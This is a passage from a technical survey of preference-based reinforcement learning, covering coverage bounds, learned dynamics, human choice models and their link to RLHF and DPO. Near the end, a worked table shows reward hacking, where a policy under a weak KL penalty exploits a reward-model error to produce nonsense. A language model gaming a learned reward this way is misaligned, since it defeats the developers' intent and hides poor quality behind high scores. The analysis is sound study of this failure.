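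When the dynamics are unknown, the learner also estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded trajectories, keeps every model that fits nearly as well, and plans for the worst combination of reward and model. The bound gains a second term, of order

H × r_max × C_P × √(log(size of the model class) / N)

where r_max is the highest possible reward of a trajectory. C_P is a coverage coefficient for the dynamics. It compares the average error in the transition probabilities along the target's path with the root-mean-square error in the recorded data. This term doesn't disappear when the target is the reference, so the guarantee of doing at least as well as the recorded behaviour now holds only up to the error in the model.

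The added term grows linearly with r_max, while κ grows exponentially under the logistic link. Knowing the dynamics therefore improves this bound most when the person finds most trajectories hard to tell apart, as with LPbRL.

Dynamics are also easier to cover than rewards. To learn a transition, the learner only needs to see its state and action together in some trajectory. If the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, the learner may need to see the target's trajectories in full. Suppose the target takes a fixed action at each of ten steps, and the recorded behaviour chooses between two actions at random. At each step, half of the records show the target's action, but only one trajectory in 1,024 shows all ten.

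Zhan and colleagues also consider a person who compares two actions in the same state by how well things would turn out if the learner acted optimally afterward. The learner can then choose the action with the higher estimated value and needs no transition model. However, the person has to know the dynamics, and their answers go out of date when the dynamics change.

### When the feedback is the bottleneck

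Zhan and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage is not enough, even when the reward is a sum over steps and the dynamics are known. In some problems, the records cover every step of the best policy well, yet no algorithm can get close to that policy, however many comparisons it has.

A two-step example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. At each step the learner chooses left or right. Half the recorded trajectories are left-left and half are right-right, so each action appears in half the records at each step. But a learner that overvalues left at the first step and undervalues it by the same amount at the second would predict every recorded answer correctly, so it can't tell from these records whether left-right is better than right-left.

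In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) reach a more favourable result by making a stronger assumption about the data. They assume that both trajectories in each comparison come from the same policy, which chooses actions based only on the current state. In the example, if the state doesn't record the first choice, such a policy's second choice can't depend on its first. It therefore produces left-right as well as left-left, which makes the error visible.

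Their algorithm fits step rewards to the comparisons by logistic regression, and alternates between a pessimistic estimate of the current policy's value and an improvement of the policy. It doesn't need to know the dynamics. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and n comparisons, the loss is at most of order

H² √(C_sa / n)

multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model. C_sa is the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the recorded policy visit any state-action pair at a given step. The result also requires classes of reward and value functions that are rich enough for the problem.

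Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound for the setting where a person gives each trajectory a noisy score instead of comparing two. In the problems they construct, each step has only one possible state and two actions, so there are no dynamics to learn and coverage is good. Any algorithm still needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy. An existing lower bound for learners that see the reward at every step is on the order of H³/ε². The extra factor of H comes from receiving one total instead of H separate rewards.

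For scores, an algorithm that doesn't know the dynamics achieves the same dependence on H and n as the best possible algorithm achieves on problems with trivial dynamics. Knowing the dynamics therefore cannot improve that dependence in the worst case, but it could still reduce the factors that the bound hides, which include the logarithms of the numbers of candidate rewards and value functions. For comparisons there is only the upper bound, so the same conclusion is plausible but unproven. We can also infer little from these worst-case bounds about any particular problem, which may have simple rewards and complicated dynamics.

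If the reward isn't a sum, the feedback can be a much greater obstacle. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, where the learner sees only the final outcome. Almost all trajectories then fail, and the learner can't tell which step went wrong. Even with deterministic transitions and good step-by-step coverage, their bound implies that a 20-step task can require more than 260,000 trajectories to bring the expected loss below 1/8.

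### Planning and asking in a learned model

A learner can use a learned model, like a known one, to construct questions and to plan without acting in the world. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) tested this on simulated robots. Its method, MoP-RL, first explores without any preferences and trains a neural network to predict how each action changes the state. To plan, it samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps those with the highest estimated reward, and samples new ones around them. The early samples are varied and the later ones are close to what the learner estimates the person wants, so planning also produces a pool of different trajectories with no extra work. MoP-RL picks pairs from this pool by information gain and shows them to the person as simulations.

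The learner can also start from a few imperfect demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, runs this policy in the learned model with different amounts of random noise, and assumes the noisier runs are worse. This gives it a rough reward function before it asks the person anything.

The baseline was PEBBLE, a leading preference-based method that has no dynamics model. A program answered the comparisons without mistakes and skipped near ties. Within each task, both methods received the same number of answers. The table separately lists the runs each method made before and after it began learning from preferences.

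| Task | Method | Earlier runs | Later runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates (60 answers) | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, camera images (1,000 answers) | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| | MoP-RL with 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% success |
| Robot arm scratching an itch (80 answers) | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward −46.1 |
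| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a learned model greatly reduces the number of runs. In the first maze, this is true only if the runs used to learn the dynamics are left out. With those included, MoP-RL made 1,030 runs and PEBBLE made 350. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the model can be reused for other users. If PEBBLE could also reuse its early exploration, the totals would be equal at five users, and MoP-RL would need fewer runs for six or more. In the maze with camera images, MoP-RL did better with fewer runs overall, but Liu and colleagues had to adapt PEBBLE, which was not designed for images.

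The experiments don't include a learner that was given the true dynamics, so they don't directly measure how much that knowledge helps, but they do give an idea of the scale. In the first maze, such a learner could have skipped the 1,000 exploratory runs and done all its planning and questioning in the model, though it would still have needed the person's answers.

In intensive care, even exploratory runs are unacceptable. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that has records of past treatment and can't try anything new, but can ask a clinician to compare trajectories. Earlier methods asked about trajectories taken from the records. The paper's algorithm, Sim-OPRL, learns a model from the records and asks about trajectories simulated in it. It is optimistic when choosing questions, so it asks about policies that might be best, and pessimistic about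 states that the records hardly cover.

For questions taken from the records, the paper proves an error bound with two terms. The first depends on the dynamics and shrinks as the number of recorded transitions grows, while the second depends on the rewards and shrinks as the number of answers grows. Asking more questions therefore doesn't reduce the first term. If the robot had records of only ten trips to the park, the standard error of the mud probability would be 0.13, and the park policy's value would be uncertain by 0.38 even if the robot knew the person's wishes exactly.

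The paper reports that asking about simulated trajectories is more efficient than asking about recorded ones, and that the learner should choose questions that narrow down which policy could be best rather than those that reveal the most about the reward function. The second finding supports the earlier objection to information gain.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, combine previously recorded comparisons with new trials. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, starts from a Gaussian prior for the utilities and a Dirichlet prior for the dynamics and updates both from the recorded comparisons. It then uses random draws to choose each pair of policies to compare, as Dueling Posterior Sampling does. Only the final policy counts, so the learner can explore freely during the trials.

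The person who judged the recorded trajectories may have been careless or may not have known the true utilities well, and the method has a parameter for each. The method also uses the recorded trajectories as evidence about w, because an expert's policy may have produced them. As with other demonstrations, the learner then needs the dynamics to interpret what the expert did, so knowing them would help it learn the utilities as well as plan.

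The loss of the final policy after K rounds is at most about

√( (10 δ₂ S²AH³ log(2KSA/δ₁) + 3SAH²ε²) / (2K(1 + log(SAH/δ₁))) )

with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, where δ₂ limits the chance that the best policy one could find from the records alone is worse than optimal by more than ε. Take a problem of the robot's size, with three states, two actions, three steps and step rewards between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than 3. With δ₁ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 1.48 if δ₂ is 0.5 and 0.47 if it is 0.05. Good records therefore make a large difference. The noise in the answers collected during the trials doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound can't show whether the dynamics or the utilities are harder to learn.

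Agnihotri and colleagues report that a practical version of the algorithm outperformed existing methods in simulations and image generation. In two of the simulations, the competing methods learned only from the records, so part of the algorithm's advantage may come from its additional data.

### A model that is wrong

All these methods allow for errors in the learned model, or can at least keep improving it. A learner that treats its model as exact does neither. Suppose the robot has the correct w but puts the probability that the park is muddy at 0.2, when it is really 0.8. The robot values the park policy at 1.4, so it turns into the park every time, but the policy is actually worth −0.4 and the robot loses 0.4 per episode. Asking the person more questions won't help, because the robot was already certain of their answers about A, B and C.

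A standard argument limits the damage. Let J be a policy's true value and Ĵ its value in the wrong model. The loss from following the chosen policy instead of the best one is

[J(best) − Ĵ(best)] + [Ĵ(best) − Ĵ(chosen)] + [Ĵ(chosen) − J(chosen)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because the learner chose the policy that looked best in its model. The other two are errors in valuing a single policy. Suppose that, for every state and action, the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities sum to at most ε. At each of the H − 1 transitions, the model then produces the wrong next state with probability at most ε/2. If R is the difference in utility between the best and worst trajectories, each valuation error is at most (H − 1)Rε/2, so the loss is at most (H − 1)Rε. For utilities that add up over steps, R can grow linearly with H, so this bound can grow with the square of the episode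 length.

For the robot, ε is 1.2 and R is 3, which gives a limit of 7.2. The actual loss is much smaller, because only one transition is uncertain and because the park appeared to be better than the road by 1.4. The wrong probability overstates the park's value by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the robot loses 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 by choosing the park. If the true probability were below 2/3, the robot would still have made the right choice and lost nothing.

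The same decomposition explains why pessimistic planning needs less data. If the learner plans for the worst model in a set that contains the true one, it can't overestimate the value of the policy it chooses, so the last bracket is never positive and only the error for the best policy remains. The extra term in the bound of Zhan and colleagues, which also contains H times the range of the reward, therefore requires the records to cover only the target. A learner that plans with a single model also needs that model to be accurate for the policy it chooses, and it tends to choose policies whose value the model overestimates.

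The robot could notice its mistake by counting its muddy trips. With a true probability of 0.8, about four of its first five trips would end in mud. If the probability were 0.2, it would see four or more muddy trips out of five less than 1% of the time.

The opposite mistake is harder to discover. If the robot's model puts the probability at 0.8 when it is really 0.2, the robot stays on the road and loses 1.4 per episode. It never enters the park, so it never gets data that contradicts the model. The second version of LPbRL would enter the park, because a place it has never visited has the largest possible bonus.

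## Do people's comparisons follow the assumed model?

The likelihood assumes that people judge a trajectory by its summed utility, apart from random mistakes, and that the chosen features cover what they care about. Testing these assumptions requires human answers, because both hold automatically when a program answers the comparisons using a known reward, as in many of the experiments so far.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

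In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object that summed utility ignores where the behaviour is leading. In one example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost any utility so far, so the summed-utility model predicts that people will tend to prefer the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

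The problem arises because people often compare segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. Let V\*(s) be the most utility the learner can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) the most it can expect if it takes action a first. The regret of a segment is

regret(τ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

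This is the utility that the segment's own actions can be expected to lose, whereas a learner's regret adds up over all its episodes. The two models are then:

- Summed utility: Pr(y = 1) = σ(w·φ(τ1) − w·φ(τ2))
- Regret: Pr(y = 1) = σ(regret(τ2) − regret(τ1))

When the dynamics are deterministic, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and

regret(τ) = V\*(first state) − [w·φ(τ) + V\*(last state)]

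Suppose a vehicle loses 1 unit per step until it reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps directly away from it both have a summed utility of −2, so the model that compares summed utilities predicts that people will choose each segment with probability 0.5. But the segment that moves away leaves the vehicle four steps further from the goal than the other does. It therefore has a regret of 4, compared with 0 for the segment that approaches the goal, and the regret model predicts that people will choose the approaching segment with probability 0.982.

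When transitions are deterministic, the models agree on any two trajectories that start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because the start states have equal value and no reward remains after the final states. The models can differ on such trajectories when transitions are stochastic.

### How the dynamics get into the likelihood

Chance affects the delivery robot's outcomes. In trajectories B and C, the robot turns into the park. On a dry day that is the right decision, so both have zero regret, even though C ends in mud. A has a regret of 1.4, the expected utility lost by staying on the road. After rain, when the probability of mud is 0.8, A has zero regret and B and C each have 0.4.

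| Comparison | Summed utility, any weather | Regret, dry day | Regret, after rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.401 |
| A over C | 0.731 | 0.198 | 0.599 |
| B over C | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On a dry day the models rank A and C in opposite orders. The regret model also predicts that the person will change their answers when it rains, even though the trajectories are the same. Under this model the transition probabilities no longer cancel, because V\* and Q\* depend on them. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics would have to estimate them before it could interpret any answer, and its estimation errors would carry over into w.

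Even with known dynamics, the regret model is harder to fit. V\* is the value of the best policy for w, so the learner has to plan again for every candidate w, and the log-likelihood is generally no longer concave. Knox and colleagues reduce the work by choosing a set of policies in advance and computing each one's expected feature totals from every state. The dot product of w with each vector of totals is that policy's value from that state, and a smoothed maximum over the policies approximates V\*. A learner that knows the dynamics can compute the vectors exactly, and only has to do so once. Knox and colleagues still found this slower than fitting summed utilities, and the loss was unstable during training.

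But regret-based answers give more information about what to do than answers based on summed utility. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the person never makes a mistake. In the delivery robot example, noiseless answers based on summed utility can't determine whether the robot should enter the park, but under the regret model, a noiseless preference for B over A on a dry day can.

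But this guarantee covers only the dynamics under which the person answered. On a dry day, the robot can learn from regret-based answers only that the park policy is worth 1.4 more than the road. The true utilities (0, 1, −2) fit this, but so do (0, 0.5, 2.5), which would make the robot enter the park after rain. The pessimistic transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies here because the answers depend only on expected utilities. To distinguish the utility of mud from that of the park, the robot would need answers from days with different weather.

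### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants watched a van move around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the episode. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, while coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. The participants learned these amounts from instructions and by driving the van. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments.

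After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. They measured fit by the average negative log-likelihood on answers held out from fitting, where lower is better:

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed utility | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because participants could answer "same", and no model of this form can achieve a loss below 0.69 on such an answer.

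In a more direct test that held the difference in summed utility fixed, the values of the first and last states still affected people's answers, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that people consider more than the utility within a segment.

The researchers then estimated utilities from the answers under each model and used those utilities to plan. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-utility model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies usually earned more. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-utility model's results, and without that batch its policies were worse than moving at random.

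The van's movements were deterministic, so the experiment can't show whether people disregard bad luck when comparing trajectories, as they would under the regret model. The researchers also taught participants the utilities, which let them check the models against a known w. People with vaguer preferences of their own may answer differently.

### Mistaking advantage for utility

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) explains why methods that assume people judge by summed utility often work even if people don't. The advantage of an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, so the regret model also scores segments by adding up one number per step. If people judge by regret, the utilities that a learner fits separately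 for each state-action pair will therefore be estimates of the advantages.

This mistake does no harm as long as the estimates are exact and the dynamics stay the same. The best action in every state has a weight of zero, so a planner that maximises the total chooses optimal actions. The advantages are the true utilities after potential-based shaping, with V\* as the potential.

However, the learned weights don't stay valid when the dynamics change. On a dry day, the delivery robot would learn a weight of −1.4 for staying on the road and 0 for turning off. After rain, these weights would still send it into the park, at a loss of 0.4 per episode. Much of the reason for learning utilities was that they remain valid after such changes, and this benefit can be lost unnoticed.

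Estimation errors also cause a problem when episodes can end at different times. Comparisons of equally long segments can't show whether a constant has been added to every weight. If the learned weights around some loop sum to more than zero, the planner will go round it forever, and if every loop sums to less than zero, it will always try to end the episode. In 1,080 runs on small simulated grids, acting directly on the advantages gave different results from planning with them as utilities 75 times. This rule predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. Including zero-value steps after the end of the episode brought the highest weight in each state closer to zero but did not remove the bias. A program that followed the regret model gave all the answers in these tests.

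*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids the confusion by not estimating utilities. It replaces the advantage in the regret model with the action's log-probability under the policy, so it can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without planning. That suits a learner with a single fixed environment, but it leaves no utility vector to plan with when the environment changes.

### When the person is wrong about the world

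The regret model assumes that the person knows the dynamics and the optimal policy. Suppose the delivery robot knows the park is dry, but the person thinks it has rained. Under the regret model, the person will choose A over B with probability 0.599. The robot assumes the person knows the park is dry, so it will conclude that they like the park less than the road, stay on the road, and lose 1.4 per episode.

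Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, raise this objection and offer an alternative called the bootstrapped return. It scores a segment by

w·φ(τ) + v(last state)

where v is whatever future utility the person expects from that state, rightly or wrongly. The learner estimates v along with w and then discards it. This amounts to adding one feature for each possible last state, so the log-likelihood remains concave and the dynamics cancel again. If people actually judge by summed utility, v is simply zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same kind of choice model.

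Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two people's answers differed, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short trajectories to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than anyone would answer. Learning was faster when both trajectories ended in the same state, because v then cancels. A learner that knows the dynamics can construct such pairs.

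Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also doubt that people know the optimal policy. In their model, people add to a trajectory's utility the future utility they would expect if the policy they are watching continued, and they may misjudge this future utility by a limited amount. Someone would therefore prefer a robot that is approaching its goal to one that is leaving it, without having to know the best route. This model is convenient when the dynamics are known, because the expected future utility under a fixed policy is w times the features that policy is expected to collect. The learner can add these features to φ(τ) and use the ordinary logistic likelihood.

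| Model | What people add to the segment's utility | Dynamics needed to fit w? | Log-likelihood concave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed utility | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Regret | The optimal future, minus what was possible at the start, with luck removed | Yes, with planning for every w | Generally not |
| Bootstrapped return | Any expected future, learned from the answers | No | Yes |
| *SP3O* | The future under the policy being watched | Yes, to compute expected features | Yes, if people judge that future correctly |

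When people compare whole episodes, there is no future utility left to add, so every model except regret reduces to summed utility. A learner that can show complete trajectories therefore avoids much of the dispute over which model people follow, but the person has to watch for longer.

### Getting people to answer by the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer rather than change the model to fit people. They used the delivery van again and compared each treated group with a control group.

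Showing people each segment's summed utility or regret moved their answers towards the model based on that quantity (p < 0.01 for both, with about 40 people per group). This requires the true utilities, which a real learner wouldn't have. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had the same effect (p < 0.01, ten people per group). But closer agreement with a model doesn't guarantee better policies. The learner derived comparatively poor policies from the answers of the group trained on summed utility, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to what such answers leave undetermined about the utilities.

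In another experiment, people learned the method on the van and then judged a spaceship in a different grid with different rewards. Training on summed utility carried over (p < 0.01), while training on regret did not. Participants in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve people's judgments, since even the untrained group followed the regret model more closely than the trained group followed summed utility.

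The simplest change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made people's answers more consistent with summed utility (p < 0.05, nine people per group). Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect.

A final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that good decisions could turn out badly. Neither the earlier question about decision-making nor a new one moved people significantly towards its intended model. The new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it earned on the way, but it moved them towards regret instead. Whether people forgive bad luck remains poorly tested, even though the models' predictions about whole trajectories differ on this point.

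All these groups except the first were small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers instead of people, so a few unusual participants could have influenced the results. Still, the wording of the question seems worth attention. A learner that knows the dynamics can calculate how likely each outcome is, so it should ask people to judge what happened without considering how likely it was.

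### When a feature is missing

Even someone who judges purely by summed utility may care about something that φ(τ) leaves out. Let z be the difference between two trajectories on the missing feature and u its weight for the person. With the linear link and comparisons that cover every direction of w, the estimate converges to

w + u·b, where b = (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ Σ x z

The vector b contains the weights that best predict the missing feature from the recorded ones. The estimate therefore attributes the missing feature's effect to the recorded features that predict it, and more answers of the same kind don't correct this.

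The logistic link gives no such simple formula, but the same thing happens. Suppose the delivery robot can't detect mud and records it as park, so B and C have identical features. If it collects many comparisons on dry days, each between one run of each policy, the park wins 75.8% of the time, and the robot estimates that the park trajectory is worth 1.14 more than A. If it collects them after rain, the park wins only 39.1% of the time and the estimate is −0.44. The estimated utilities therefore depend on the weather when the answers were collected. A robot that learned on dry days would keep entering the park after rain, because its model no longer distinguishes wet trips from dry ones.

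A missing feature also biases the estimates when it is unrelated to the recorded ones. Suppose the recorded features favour one trajectory by 2, and the missing feature adds 2 to this half the time and subtracts 2 the other half. The person chooses that trajectory with probability 0.982 or 0.5, which averages 0.741. The learner therefore estimates a gap of 1.05 instead of 2, because it attributes the missing feature's effect to random error in the person's choices.

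The future value of a segment's last state can also be a missing feature. Marklund and Van Roy point to early experiments by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which rewards fitted by assuming that people compare summed utility reflected anticipated rewards. In chess, for example, a learner could assign utility to capturing the queen in itself, even though the person values the capture only as a step towards winning.

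To detect a missing feature, the learner can show the person two different trajectories with the same recorded features. The model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either, so if they keep choosing the same one, something is missing from the features. A learner that knows the dynamics can construct such pairs, but the usual selection rules never choose them. Both information gain and the D-optimal score assume that the recorded features are complete, so both are zero when the difference in features, x, is zero.

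A learner that detects a missing feature can learn features from data, as Brown and colleagues did for Atari games before fitting a linear reward. The learned features depend on the data, so if no training trajectory crosses mud, training doesn't push the network to represent it. The Gaussian-process model of Bıyık and colleagues instead handles utility that isn't linear in the recorded features. It still assigns equal utility to trajectories with equal features, so it can't compensate for something the robot didn't measure.

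### Answers that no single utility vector explains

Some patterns of answers don't fit any utility function, whatever features it uses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, notes that people's preferences can form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose someone ignores delays of two minutes but not of four. They compare a muddy ten-minute route, a cleaner twelve-minute route and a spotless fourteen-minute route. They prefer the second to the first and the third to the second because each is cleaner, but the first to the third because it is faster. Any utility function ranks the three routes, so it must get at least one of these answers wrong.

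Mixing answers from several people can also leave no single w that fits them all, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose half the answers come from someone with utilities (0, 1, −2) and half from someone with utilities (0, 1, 1), who likes mud as much as the park. If there are equal numbers of all three comparisons and road is fixed at zero, the best single fit is about (0, 0.83, −0.36).

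| Comparison | Actual share of answers | Predicted by the best single w |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.881 | 0.840 |
| C over A | 0.575 | 0.615 |
| B over C | 0.726 | 0.767 |

The fitted w describes someone who mildly dislikes mud, which is true of neither person, although the fit looks reasonable. After rain, a robot using this w would enter the park, which has utility 2 for the second person and −0.4 for the first.

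If each answer is labeled with the person who gave it, the learner can fit a separate w for each person, though with fewer answers for each. Without those labels, more comparisons may not help. The survey cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers alone can't identify the hidden types of people who gave them, and that the learner needs rankings of three or more options.

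## How does this setting relate to reinforcement learning from human feedback as practised?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward to people's judgements and trains a policy on it. Its best-known systems use the same logistic likelihood as the delivery robot, but they usually replace w·φ(τ) with a neural network, and they improve the policy by trial and error instead of value iteration.

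### Comparing video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought preference learning to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of joints. Earlier methods had handled much simpler tasks, often with features that someone had designed by hand. The system runs three processes side by side:

1. A policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
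2. The system cuts the resulting trajectories into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person pairs of them.
3. A set of neural networks learns to predict the reward of each step from all the answers so far.

The preference model is logistic in z, the difference in summed reward between two clips, except that it assumes people answer at random 10% of the time. The probability of preferring a clip is therefore 0.05 + 0.9σ(z). When z is 10, this raises the expected rate of mistakes from one in 22,000 answers to one in 20, so a single mistake lowers the log-likelihood by 3 instead of 10. However, the log-likelihood is no longer concave, even for linear utilities.

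The learner had no model of the dynamics. The physics simulator contained them exactly, but the learner used it only to try out actions. The learner also couldn't reset the simulator to a state of its choice, so the two clips in a pair usually began in different states.

To choose questions, the system drew many pairs of clips and kept those on which its networks disagreed most. This disagreement score, like information gain, is zero for two identical clips. But Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and report that in some tasks the system did worse with it than without it.

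Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They gave 700 answers for each of the eight robotics tasks, which is under an hour's work per task. The system learned most of the original tasks without seeing their rewards, and learned to make a simulated robot do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. It used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the work of Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

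Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine a constant added to every reward, so the system shifts the rewards to have a mean of zero. In a task that can end early, the choice of constant could change the plan.

### A language model knows its own dynamics

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. Each action simply adds its token to the end of the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly. All the randomness comes from the policy and the choice of prompt.

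Several of the earlier difficulties do not arise when a language model is trained from human feedback. The learner can generate any number of replies to the same prompt, so both trajectories in a comparison start in the same state. Because the transitions are deterministic, summed utility and regret predict the same answers about complete replies to the same prompt. A feature that depends on the whole reply, such as whether it contradicts itself, needs no extra memory because the state already contains the whole text.

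Knowing the dynamics exactly doesn't make planning easy when the state is the whole text so far. Value iteration saves work when many trajectories pass through the same state, because the learner only has to work out the best continuation from that state once. Different texts are different states, so replies that have diverged never reach the same state again. With 50,000 tokens to choose from and 100 tokens per reply, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies, and working backwards would mean evaluating all of them. Developers instead sample replies, score them and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

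The dynamics are no longer known when something other than the model adds to the text. If the model asks the user a question, the next state includes the user's answer, and nobody can write down the probability of each possible answer. A calculator's output is predictable, but a search engine's changes from day to day. Agnihotri and colleagues note that people's satisfaction with a language model often depends on a whole series of exchanges. Learning from comparisons of conversations therefore requires estimating the dynamics, for example with simulated users.

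### Where the linear form survives

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model on text. People then rank several replies to each prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the developers fine-tune the language model on the learned reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that changes the policy in small steps.

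The reward model is a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The input to this new layer is a vector φ(τ) computed from the prompt and reply. If the layer's weights are w, the reward is w·φ(τ), which is the linear model again. Zhu and colleagues treat a prompt as a state and a complete reply as one action, so there are no transitions. They also assume that φ is fixed, whereas InstructGPT's reward training could change the earlier layers that compute it.

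With n comparisons and d features, the error in w then shrinks like √(d/n), measured in the directions the comparisons have tested. This doesn't guarantee a good policy, because Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which always choosing the reply with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

A small example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose three replies have utilities of 1, 0 and −1. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the third with the second only once. The third reply wins that comparison with probability 0.269. If it does, maximum likelihood rates it as far above the second as the model allows, and the learner chooses it, losing 2 units of utility relative to the first reply. The expected loss is therefore 0.54. Another million comparisons of the first two replies would not change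 this. A pessimistic learner would choose the first reply.

Zhu and colleagues also compare two ways to learn from rankings. The first fits the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to several options, to the whole ranking. In this model, the probability that a reply ranks first is its share of the total strength, the probability that another ranks second is its share of what remains, and so on. The second, used by InstructGPT, splits each ranking into pairs and treats them as independent comparisons. A ranking of four replies gives six pairs. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but four replies have only 24 possible orders, so the pairs can't be independent. Both methods converge to the true w, but fitting the whole ranking gives less random error in large samples.

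### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

In practice, developers often handle the risk of overrated replies by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. Write q for the prompt, u(q, τ) for the learned utility of reply τ, π₀ for the reference policy and μ for the strength of the penalty. The learner maximises

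E[u(q, τ)] − μ E[log(π(τ | q) / π₀(τ | q))]

where both averages are over replies that π produces. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the policies are the same and positive otherwise. To solve this, define

π\*(τ | q) = π₀(τ | q) e^(u(q, τ)/μ) / Z(q)

where Z(q) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into μ log Z(q) minus μ times the divergence of π from π\*. Only the second term depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π\*. The best policy therefore keeps the reference probabilities but multiplies each by e^(u/μ).

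Suppose the reward model has given a nonsensical reply a utility of 10 by mistake.

| Reply | Learned utility | Probability under π₀ | Under π\*, μ = 1 | Under π\*, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.9 | 0.542 | 0.002 |
| Better | 2 | 0.1 | 0.445 | 0.011 |
| Nonsense | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.013 | 0.987 |

With μ = 1, the penalty nearly cancels the error, because the reference policy almost never writes the nonsense. Halving μ makes the policy write it almost every time. This is reward hacking, in which the policy scores highly on the learned reward by exploiting a flaw in it. Zhu and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2022), who observed that the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a learned reward continues.

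The penalty is a rough form of pessimism, since it discourages replies that the reference policy rarely writes. It also makes the scale of the utilities matter. Doubling every utility has the same effect as halving μ, whereas doubling them changed nothing for the delivery robot.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to avoid a separate reward model. Solving it for the utility gives

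u(q, τ) = μ log(π\*(τ | q) / π₀(τ | q)) + μ log Z(q)

Every utility function therefore has a matching policy, and the policy determines the utility up to a constant for each prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share that constant, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model:

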